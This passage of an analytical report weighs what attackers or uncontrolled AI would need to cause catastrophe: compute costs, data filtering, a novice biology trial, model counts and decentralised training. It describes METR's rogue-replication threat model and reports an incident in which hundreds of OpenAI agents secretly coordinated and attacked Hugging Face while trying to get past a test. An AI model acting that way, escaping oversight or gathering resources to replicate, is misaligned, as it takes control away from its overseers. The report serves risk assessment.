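| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further analysis, mitigation and approval |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | A documented safety margin below the company's "red lines" |

DeepSeek says that before it releases a model's weights, it will test the model without its website's protections, because people who download the weights do not get those protections. It can also offer a model online while keeping the weights private. Exame (2026) stresses that the policy does not withhold the weights of any particular model.

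L1 and L2 depend on what others have already published. If a rival releases a stronger model, the L1 limit rises with it, and a DeepSeek model that needed special approval one day may need only a routine assessment the next. Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier also depends on what others have published. Such policies can stop a company from being first to publish a dangerous ability, but they provide much less protection once a less cautious developer has done so. DeepSeek's red lines don't depend on rivals, but the company's own staff judge whether a model stays below them.

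It is also unclear whether the policy still applies. Guancha found on 4 December that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, but did not explain why. DeepSeek may have dropped the policy or may be revising it. According to Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?*, which relies on Russian retellings, founder Liang Wenfeng told investors in July that the company would open even its strongest models.

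Few Chinese developers publish enough for outsiders to check such promises. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies and found published safety results for only 3.6% of them.

### Does removing hazardous data work?

Moonshot's method would let a developer publish a model without its most dangerous abilities. With a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, an attacker can usually undo safeguards added after the main training, but a model that never learned something has no hidden knowledge of it to recover.

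O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They compiled a list of terms common in papers on potentially dangerous biology. A program flagged documents containing at least two of these terms, which made up about 8% of the main training text. The strictest filter removed all of them. A milder filter, used for the last part of training, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

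The researchers tested the models' knowledge with questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. When the filtered models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on papers about the removed subjects. The filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text, which quickly broke those earlier safeguards, did not restore the knowledge either.

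But 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. Each attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack would cost little more. They think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power. The test questions and papers they used had cost their original creators more than $200,000 to assemble, and collecting truly dangerous material would require scarcer expertise.

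Filtering also failed when the researchers gave the models a relevant abstract with the missing information, which let them answer well. Another safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. That is reassuring when the person needs only simple facts, but less so when a model can combine many documents into a plan.

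The models in the study were small and weak by 2026 standards, and they only answered multiple-choice questions. Moonshot has since tried filtering on K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, more than 400 times as many. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk reductions. The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model still beat its predecessor. Nobody outside the company has verified these results, and they don't show how much fine-tuning would restore the lost performance.

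The two tests are too different to compare directly, but the kind of knowledge involved may explain the weaker result in hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge that appears in only a small part of the training text. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot kept because customers pay for it. Filtering is therefore more promising against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, and in both cases it does more to stop an untrained user than a group with its own experts and data.

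## What would an attacker need besides the model?

An attacker who already has a capable model still needs enough computing power to run it for as long as the attack takes. They also need what any large crime requires: money, a way to reach the target, materials, skilled people, secrecy and time. An AI acting outside anyone's control would need several of the same things and would have to get them by itself.

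### How many copies can an attacker run?

An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by using other software. The number of agents a machine can support is

copies = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent

Suppose a rented server produces 5,000 tokens a second and each agent needs 50, so the server can run 100 agents. At $20 an hour, it costs about $175,000 a year, or $1,750 per agent. The 100 agents together cost about as much as one well-paid engineer. A million agents would need 10,000 such servers and cost about $1.75 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a large company or a state could pay for a million agents, but very few others could.

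The $20 an hour is the midpoint of the hardware section's $16 to $24 range for an eight-chip server. The 5,000 tokens a second is much less certain, because it depends on the model's size and on how much text each agent keeps in memory. GLM-5.3 Flash, rounded to 4 bits, leaves about 467 gigabytes free on an eight-chip server. If each agent needed 15 gibibytes of cache, which Epoch AI estimated for a 20,000-token output on a gaming card, the server could hold only about 29 agents. Running a million agents would then cost about $6 billion a year. Some newer designs store the same text in much less memory, so the true cost could be lower.

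Someone who rents the whole example server to run a single agent still pays $20 an hour, a hundred times as much per agent as someone who fills it. Buying tokens from a hosting company is much cheaper for small users because many customers share each server.

For a hacker, it may be more useful to count attempts than agents. At the prices in AISI's July 2026 study, $10,000 buys about 118 attempts at a simulated network attack with Claude Opus 4.6, or about 8,400 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's later price rise could cut its figure to about 1,800.

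The supply of fast memory attached to AI chips also limits how many agents the world can run. According to an October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. A million frontier agents would use 0.6% to 3% of that memory, so a customer running that many would be hard to miss, but a thousand would use at most 0.003%.

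Companies that train frontier models have an advantage over someone who downloads one, because they can run copies on the chips they used for training, while a download provides only the weights. *Counting AGIs* quotes an older estimate that about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 could run in parallel, each producing 10 words a second.

None of these numbers is equivalent to a number of skilled workers. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own real work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. Running a thousand agents instead of one doesn't help if they all fail at the same step.

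### Ord's argument about inference

Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that the cost of running models changes who can use them. For years, developers improved models mainly through larger training runs, and the finished model was fairly cheap to run. Reasoning models get part of their ability from the computing they use on each task. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing on a task can improve performance as much as scaling up pre-training by 3 to 10 times, although the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

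If an ability takes 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every task. Ord concludes that stolen and open weights would become somewhat less valuable to people who want to use them at scale. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of his report, left out the "somewhat".

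Ord himself points out that the effect may be the opposite for an attacker with only a few tasks. Someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon doesn't need a million copies of a model and can spend heavily on a handful of questions. If extra inference makes up for weaker training, more models become good enough for that person, including older ones that anyone can download.

Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks that take many steps and have an objective way to check the answer, as in some mathematics and programming. Hacking often fits that description, because the attacker can test whether an exploit works and try again. In laboratory work, each test is an experiment that may take days and use up materials.

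Richer users can also get better performance from the same model by paying for more inference. Ord notes that OpenAI was already charging ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference. The number of people who have downloaded a model therefore overstates how many can get its best performance, especially on hard tasks.

The barrier Ord describes may be temporary. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that although users pay for inference every time, the dollar cost of reaching a given ability falls quickly. If a task costs $100,000 this year and the cost falls by 80% each year, a buyer with only $1,000 could afford it in just under three years.

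### Falling prices for old abilities, rising costs for new ones

To find out how quickly that cost falls, *The Price of Progress* combines old price lists with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. Multiplying the two gives the cost of running the whole test. The researchers then estimated how this cost changed over time for models with the same score, using data from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

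| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price, all models (90% interval) | Yearly fall in price, open-weight models (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6-fold (2.2 to 9.6) |
| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7-fold (1.9 to 11.3) |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32.2) | Too few models |

The open-weight column is probably the better guide to an attacker's costs. Many companies can host an open-weight model, and competition keeps profit margins small, so the fall in price mostly reflects better hardware and methods. At 4.6-fold a year, an attack that needs $1 million of inference today would need about $10,000 in three years. Software repair is the closest of these tests to hacking, but its result comes from only 13 data points and is consistent with no fall in price.

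Estimates of how fast prices are falling can be much higher when they are based on the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a drop of more than tenfold at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, and *The Price of Progress* cites token-price estimates of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. But an attacker has to pay for the whole task, and that cost falls more slowly because reasoning models use many more tokens per answer.

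Prices also fall fastest for the newest abilities. For models in the highest band of GPQA scores, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the lowest band. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, the price of a new one could drop steeply in its first year or two.

The cost of getting the best available result has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, even as the price of inference has fallen. If that price falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, a record score costs ten times as much. Attackers therefore pay less over time for an ability that already exists, but more to get the newest one.

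Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares these costs with human wages. Ord takes a task that an agent completes in half of its attempts and divides the agent's cost by the hours a person would need. Using a METR chart that puts a human software engineer at $120 an hour at best, he finds that the agents' cheapest rates range from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3.

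The hourly cost rises sharply as tasks get longer. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. o3 costs $350 an hour on the longest tasks it can handle, and it still fails half of them. Ord warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were partly estimates and may be several times too high. His data also cover only a few models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern is more useful than the dollar figures.

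The engineer's wage may be the wrong comparison for a criminal. Many engineers would refuse the job at any price, and one who accepted could later go to the police. An attacker who can't find a trustworthy engineer to do the work might pay more than $120 an hour for an AI agent.

A chip shortage could keep the best models expensive for longer. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that scarcity will raise the price of access to frontier models, particularly for agents that work with long texts, and move ordinary users to smaller models, which it expects to match today's frontier quickly. A shortage would therefore cause a longer delay for an attacker who needs the newest model than for one who can use last year's.

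### From a plan to an operation

Computing is only one requirement, and most attacks fail if any requirement is missing. Suppose an attack has six requirements, and the attacker has an independent 50% chance of meeting each. The attack then succeeds 1.6% of the time. A model that guarantees one requirement raises this to 3.1%, while a model that raises all six from 50% to 70% brings it to 11.8%. If the attacker has only a 1% chance of meeting one requirement, the attack succeeds at most 1% of the time, even if the model guarantees the other five.

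A model can therefore be extremely good at one part of an attack and still add little to the danger. It increases the danger most when it helps with the hardest part, or helps a little with every part.

Cyberattacks need few materials, and software can do much of the skilled work. The hard part is gaining access. Real organisations have staff and software watching for intruders, which AISI's simulated networks lacked, and the flaw an attacker relies on may be repaired before the attack is ready. To cause a catastrophe, the attacker would also have to disable something that many people's lives depend on, or hit a very large number of targets before their owners could respond.

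Computing is a small part of the cost of a biological attack. The attacker also needs a place to work, equipment, the right materials and someone able to use them, and a model can at most provide instructions.

A plot's secrecy depends on how many people take part and for how long. If each participant has a 1% chance of exposing the plot in any month, a group of ten has a 30% chance of staying hidden for a year, and one person working alone has an 89% chance. The 1% is invented, but the comparison suggests that AI could make an attack more likely by letting one person do the work of ten, even if it adds no skills that a group of ten could not have recruited. This secrecy advantage shrinks if the attacker uses a hosting company that keeps logs.

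AI can shorten the planning and programming in an attack, but it does less to speed up steps that depend on deliveries or cell growth. The longer an operation takes, the more chances there are to discover it.

### The laboratory trial with novices

The best evidence on hands-on laboratory skill comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is not known to cause disease.

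The researchers assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off. Participants received no laboratory instruction beyond safety training. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

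The interval is so wide because very few participants succeeded. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, but it counts against the large effect the forecasters expected.

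The smaller measures tended to favor the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

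Models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices could not always tell. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the models.

The trial could easily understate or overstate how hard a real attack would be. The work was easier than an attacker's would be, because the laboratory and materials were already there and participants could do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one process. But the novices had only eight weeks and limited training in using AI, and they could not study outside the sessions. The models are also more than a year old. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, arrived in the last weeks of the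 trial, and later models may make fewer of the errors that held people back. Hong and colleagues say the result is unsuitable as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also doesn't show how much AI would help trained biologists. They can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, so AI might help them more than it helps novices, although they also need less help.

### An AI that acts on its own

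The attacker might also be an AI rather than a person. In 2024 METR described a threat model it calls rogue replication, in which AI agents that no human controls obtain resources and use them to run more copies of themselves. The agents would first need a copy of their own weights. They would then need to obtain money, obtain computing power and avoid being shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to any of the last three, but it was unsure whether such agents would become an important threat.

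The first requirement is money, because the agents have to cover their own running costs. In the example above, an agent costs $1,750 a year, or 20 cents an hour. If each agent earned or stole twice its cost, it could pay for itself and one more copy, and the population would double every year. At that rate, 1,000 agents would become a million in ten years, or in three years if each brought in ten times its cost.

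Growth would probably slow well before that, because the copies would compete with one another for the same customers or victims, and with legitimate businesses running similar models. Once an ability is cheap, nobody pays much for the work it can do, so falling inference prices would lower the agents' income as well as their costs.

Computing power may be harder to obtain than money. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and sellers generally want to know who is buying. Agents without a legal identity would have to act through a person or company, or use other people's machines without permission, and somebody may notice either one.

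Ord's report helps explain why agents could still spread out. Training a frontier model takes one very large data centre, but inference can run in many small ones. Agents that spread to small machines would be less capable, however, because those machines can run only weaker models.

Whether the population survives depends on a race between growth and removal. Suppose it multiplies by g each year and the authorities then remove a share s of it. It keeps growing only if

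g × (1 − s) > 1

To shrink the population, the authorities have to remove more than half the agents each year if g is 2, and more than 90% if g is 10. A small population might hide for a long time, but a larger one uses more electricity, rents more machines and moves more money, so s should rise as the population grows. The population will therefore most likely stop growing at some size, with some agents surviving.

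A low limit on the number of uncontrolled agents is reassuring only if a small number of them cannot do much harm. Losing a few thousand chips to them would barely affect the world's computing supply, and legitimate companies would still run far more copies. To cause a catastrophe, a few hundred or a few thousand agents would need either an ability that lets them do disproportionate damage or control that people had already given them over something important.

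### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Roughly 700 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work independently on a very hard hacking test. About 1,200 of them found one another through a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the 700 that joined the attack came from this group.

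The agents were trying to get past the test. One of them created the board and, as its computing budget ran down, passed its work to a new agent with more resources, which then assigned jobs to the others. Investigators from OpenAI and an outside team at METR and Redwood Research reconstructed this afterwards. Until then, people had believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

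At the example rates, 700 agents need seven servers, which would cost about $20,000 for the six days that the Washington Examiner says the attack lasted. Axios says the outside investigation took six days, so the attack may have been shorter. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens for a leading closed model, the same work would cost about $180,000. Running 20,000 agents for six days at the example rates would cost about $580,000. A well-funded criminal group could pay any of these sums, though it might not have a model as capable as OpenAI's.

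The incident is evidence for only some of the steps that rogue replication requires. The agents organised themselves and broke into a real company without anyone telling them to. But OpenAI supplied and paid for the computing, so they never had to earn money or find machines that nobody could switch off.

### Which resource runs out first?

The table compares the three dangers for an attacker, or an AI, that already has a capable model. Most of the entries are judgements rather than measurements.

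| Requirement | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Uncontrolled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Modest for one target, large for thousands at once | Small | Large and continuous if it is to grow |
| Money | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars in computing | Mostly for the laboratory, equipment and staff | Enough income to cover its own running costs |
| Access or materials | A way into defended systems | Controlled materials and a place to work | Chips or accounts from sellers who check identities |
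| Skilled hands | Few, as software does much of the work | Trained people at the bench | Few, except for physical tasks |
| Secrecy | Until the damage is done | Throughout months of preparation | For as long as it runs |
| Time | Days to months | Months or longer | Possibly years to reach a large scale |
| Probably binds first | Access to well-defended targets | Skilled hands and materials | Computing that nobody can switch off |

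Cheaper AI loosens the limit on cyberattacks more than on other attacks, because that limit is the skill needed to break into defended systems, and models are gaining that skill. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix weaknesses, so the limit may remain. With a lower price per token, an uncontrolled AI could run more copies of itself for the same money, but each copy would still have to run on a machine that someone could find.

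Cheaper models ease biological attacks less than other kinds of attack. A novice who can afford ten times as many answers still has to obtain the materials and do the lab work by hand. If laboratory equipment could do that work, a scenario Hong and colleagues did not test, materials would be the main thing a would-be attacker lacked.

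## How many actors could build or obtain such a system?

By mid-2025, twelve organisations had publicly trained a model at roughly the scale of GPT-4. Probably more than a million people own a gaming graphics card that can run a smaller model someone else has trained. The number of actors who could obtain a dangerous system therefore depends mostly on whether they must train it themselves or can download it.

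### Developers of large models

Epoch AI keeps a list of publicly disclosed models that took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, about half as much as GPT-4. The list stops in mid-2025, when it held 33 models from 12 developers. Seven of the developers are American, three Chinese, one French and one Saudi. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33. Only two, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had passed 10^26 FLOP.

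Epoch AI built the list by reviewing recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a run, then searching public leaderboards for other models that scored as well as known large ones. Developers often reveal little, so Epoch AI rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and considers ten speculative. It inferred some figures from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known figures, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might belong on the list.

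At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, renting enough H100 chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million to $21 million. Almost any state and thousands of companies could pay that. Most of them presumably lacked the chips, the engineers or a reason to build their own model.

Some capable developers fall below the compute threshold. The list has no model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, although both were publishing strong open-weight models at the time. Alibaba used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5.

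If better methods divide the computation needed by three each year, matching GPT-4 three years later takes 1/27 of the original, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Far more developers work at roughly that scale than at GPT-4's. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022, and 221 known or likely ones by 2024. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 by May 2025.

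### Forecasts for larger models

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing that AI will use worldwide, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. Each year's largest training run takes between 5% and 50% of that training compute.

They then divide the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. Models within a factor of ten of the largest get about 90% of the computing, the next tier down gets about 9%, and so on. The program draws models at random from each tier until that tier's computing is used up, and repeats this 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models released by each date, with 90% intervals.

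| Training computation | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51 to 119) | 117 (76 to 201) | 165 (103 to 306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12 to 38) | 47 (27 to 81) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0 to 5) | 10 (1 to 20) | 27 (9 to 56) |

Epoch AI's median forecast is about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. It estimates the size of the largest training run from investment in the largest computing cluster, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then projects the number of models and assumes their compute will be distributed below that of the largest run as it has been in the past. The 2030 figure falls to 61 if investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and few developers keep up, and rises to 528 if investment reaches $1 trillion and many developers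 stay near the frontier.

The two forecasts nearly agree for the start of 2027, but a year later Epoch AI's is well above Kumar and Manning's 47. The forecasts are not independent, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. They had fitted the method to data from those same years, so a failure would have been surprising, but they call the result considerable evidence for their forecast.

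Both forecasts assume that training runs keep growing several-fold a year. If the recent slowdown in that growth lasts, fewer models will pass 10^26 FLOP than forecast, even though models may keep improving by other means.

The counts are too low because the database omits models that governments and companies train but never announce. Data on announced models are also incomplete. Epoch AI had training figures for 44 of the 70 notable base models released in 2023. It thinks the true number of models two or three orders of magnitude below the frontier could be four or more times its projection.

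### Fixed and moving thresholds

More new models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year because the largest training runs grow far beyond it. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, or about tenfold in 18 months. At that rate, a 10^26 FLOP run that only the leading developers can afford would be about a tenth the size of the largest run 18 months later, and many other developers could afford one by then. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 32 new models exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028.

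A threshold tied to the frontier behaves differently. Suppose the largest run takes a share s of the year's training computation T, and the average model within a factor of ten of it is a fraction f of its size. Those models together use 0.9 × T, so their number is

n = 0.9T / (f × s × T) = 0.9 / (f × s)

T cancels out, so growth in total computing doesn't change the number. With s at 16%, the middle of the range Kumar and Manning use, and f at 40%, n is 14. Their full simulation gives a median of 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. If more companies competed at the top, the largest developer's share would fall and the number would rise.

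Staying at the frontier is expensive. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than 20 times what it spent in all of 2023. Most developers that pass a fixed threshold will never be near the frontier.

These forecasts count models, and one developer can release many. Epoch AI's list has 33 models from 12 developers, or 2.75 per developer. At that ratio, the 24 models above 10^26 FLOP forecast for the end of 2026 would come from about nine developers, and the 81 forecast for 2028 from about 29. Both developer counts are probably too high, because the forecasts are cumulative and the same companies keep releasing new models.

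### Training over the internet

A group without a data centre could pool its members' computers, but communication between them would slow training. In ordinary training, the chips combine their results after every step, which for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size can mean sending more than two terabytes each time. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training such a model this way over home connections, at 60 megabits a second, would take about 5,000 years.

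DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, greatly reduces the communication:

1. Every participating machine or data centre, called a node, receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training text.
2. Each node trains alone for a set number of steps.
3. Each node works out how far its weights have moved and sends only that change.
4. The system averages the changes and uses the result to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous updates, which improves the result.
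5. Every node starts again from the updated model.

Nodes that exchange data every 500 steps instead of every step send 500 times less of it, and the model is only slightly worse. But the loss of efficiency grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight is like having 1.5 times less computing, and if that pattern continued, 10,000 nodes would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre.

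In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest run of this kind. They trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which takes about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Their variant of DiLoCo sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounds them heavily, and saves the rest for later messages. This makes each message 146 times smaller. Because the nodes exchanged messages only every 30 steps, they sent roughly 4,400 times less data than if they had sent everything at every step. The nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds communicating.

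Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval. A program checked samples of the submitted work to see whether each change improved the model's predictions, and it penalised participants who seemed to be copying others. At least 70 participants contributed in total, with about 17 in an average round.

The finished model, Covenant-72B, scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. That is slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok-3, and a seventh of that used to train Alibaba's 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5, which anyone could already download.

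### New actors or hidden ones?

Training models over the internet has so far added few actors. Each participant in the Covenant run needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, far more than a hobbyist owns. The system accepted at most twenty participants in one round, who would have had 160 chips in total if each had the minimum. Anyone with about $1 million could have rented enough H100s to do the same amount of computing, and an attacker would do better to download a stronger model for free.

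Other methods split the model itself between nodes, so computers with little memory can help. Pluralis Research has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way through a network of volunteers. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered machines, because most of the work is generating attempts at a task, which each machine can do alone. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model with reinforcement learning on more than 800 nodes, starting from an existing model with 32 billion weights.

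Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates held, internet runs would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years. But Covenant-72B used only about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, a similar run that Prime Intellect reported about 15 months earlier, which suggests growth has slowed a great deal.

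Epoch AI used earlier projects to judge the limits of pooling computers. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' machines, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, the scale of GPT-4's. A network with as much invested in it as Bitcoin, about $30 billion, could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks internet projects are unlikely to gather as much computing power as a frontier developer this decade.

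A volunteer project on the scale of Folding@home would be a new kind of actor, since none of its members could train such a model alone. It would also be hard to keep secret, because it would have to recruit thousands of strangers.

An actor that already has the money and chips can hide a training run more easily. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates community projects from large companies that spread one run over several of their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the second kind with a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites. A state or company could use the same methods to divide a run among data centres too small to attract attention. A regulator would then leave that actor out of its count, though the number of capable actors would be the same.

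Google's newest version seems meant for the large companies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups of chips that keep working when another group fails. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In simulation, a conventional cluster of that size that could shrink to exclude failed chips spent only 40% of its time on useful work. Dividing it into 16 independent groups raised that to 86%. The physical experiments used only thousands of chips. The method makes huge training runs more reliable but no cheaper for a small group.

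### Owners and renters

Many more actors can run or adapt a model that somebody else has trained, but nobody has counted them. The supply of chips sets one upper limit. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, enough for about 650,000 of the 24-chip clusters needed for a model like Kimi K3.

The number of owners must be far smaller, because big companies own hundreds of thousands of chips each. Thousands of companies, universities and government bodies probably own at least 24 such chips, though this is a guess based on the $720,000 price.

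Renting makes this route available to many more actors. If 1% of the chip stock were available for short rentals, it would supply about 6,500 clusters at any moment. If each cluster took a new customer every week, about 340,000 customers could use one in a year. Smaller models need only an eight-chip server, so the same chips could serve about a million customers.

Gaming cards are harder to count. There are more than a billion personal computers. If between one in 1,000 and one in 100 has a card with enough memory for a useful model, 1 to 10 million computers could run one. Most of their owners have probably never run a language model at home.

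Online activity gives a rough idea of how many people work with models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and reports that uploads to Hugging Face have tripled since 2023. One person can have many projects, and many projects are only a few lines of code, so the number of people who can adapt a model is probably well below 5.6 million. Some people have already made the change an attacker would want, and have shared thousands of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed.

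### Does AI remove the skill barrier?

Skill matters most for actors who train a model from scratch. The Covenant team used a standard model design and a published training method, but the run still needed expert attention. When too few participants joined, the team changed the training schedule to make the run longer. Progress stalled late in the run, and the team found that shrinking each shared update by about a third helped. A beginner might have spent the whole budget before noticing either problem.

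An actor with enough money can hire people with the necessary expertise. Kumar and Manning point to xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers that joined OpenAI and Google in training very large models. A criminal group would find it harder to recruit such people.

The easier routes take much less skill. Someone with a gaming graphics card can install free software and download a model by following instructions. Repeating a published fine-tuning recipe takes some programming and patience. Designing a new set of practice tasks for reinforcement learning requires a specialist.

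AI assistance probably removes most of the barrier to running and fine-tuning small models. These are programming tasks with many public examples, and the assistant gets feedback within minutes on whether a command worked. The trial in which AI gave novices little help in a biology laboratory is a poor guide here, because that work depended on manual skill.

A mistake in a large training run may appear only after weeks of expensive computing, and frontier developers keep much of what they have learned private. Models that fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff are unlikely to replace the experts on a training team, but they can still help a small team do more.

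Even if hardware stayed the same, better AI assistants could greatly increase the number of capable actors. Suppose ten million people own a suitable card and 1% of them, or 100,000 people, can fine-tune a model. If AI help raised that share to 20%, two million people could do it.

### Actors by route

The two training rows in the table convert Kumar and Manning's median forecasts of the number of models into numbers of developers, assuming 2.75 models per developer. The other rows are rough judgements. Training costs include only the computing for the final run.

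| Route | Minimum cost | Measured, mid-2025 | Inferred, end of 2026 | Inferred, end of 2027 | Inferred, end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model above 10^26 FLOP | $140 million to $210 million | 2 developers | About 10 | About 20 | About 30 |
| Train a model above 10^25 FLOP | $14 million to $21 million | 12 developers | About 30 | About 40 | About 60 |
| Own a cluster that runs the largest open-weight models | $720,000 | No count | Thousands | Thousands | Thousands |
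| Rent chips to run or fine-tune a downloaded model | $20 to a few thousand dollars | No count | Hundreds of thousands | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Millions |
| Run a small model on a gaming card | Under $2,500 | No count | 1 to 10 million | Millions | Millions |
| Use a model on a provider's computers | A few dollars to several hundred | No count | Hundreds of millions | Hundreds of millions or more | Hundreds of millions or more |

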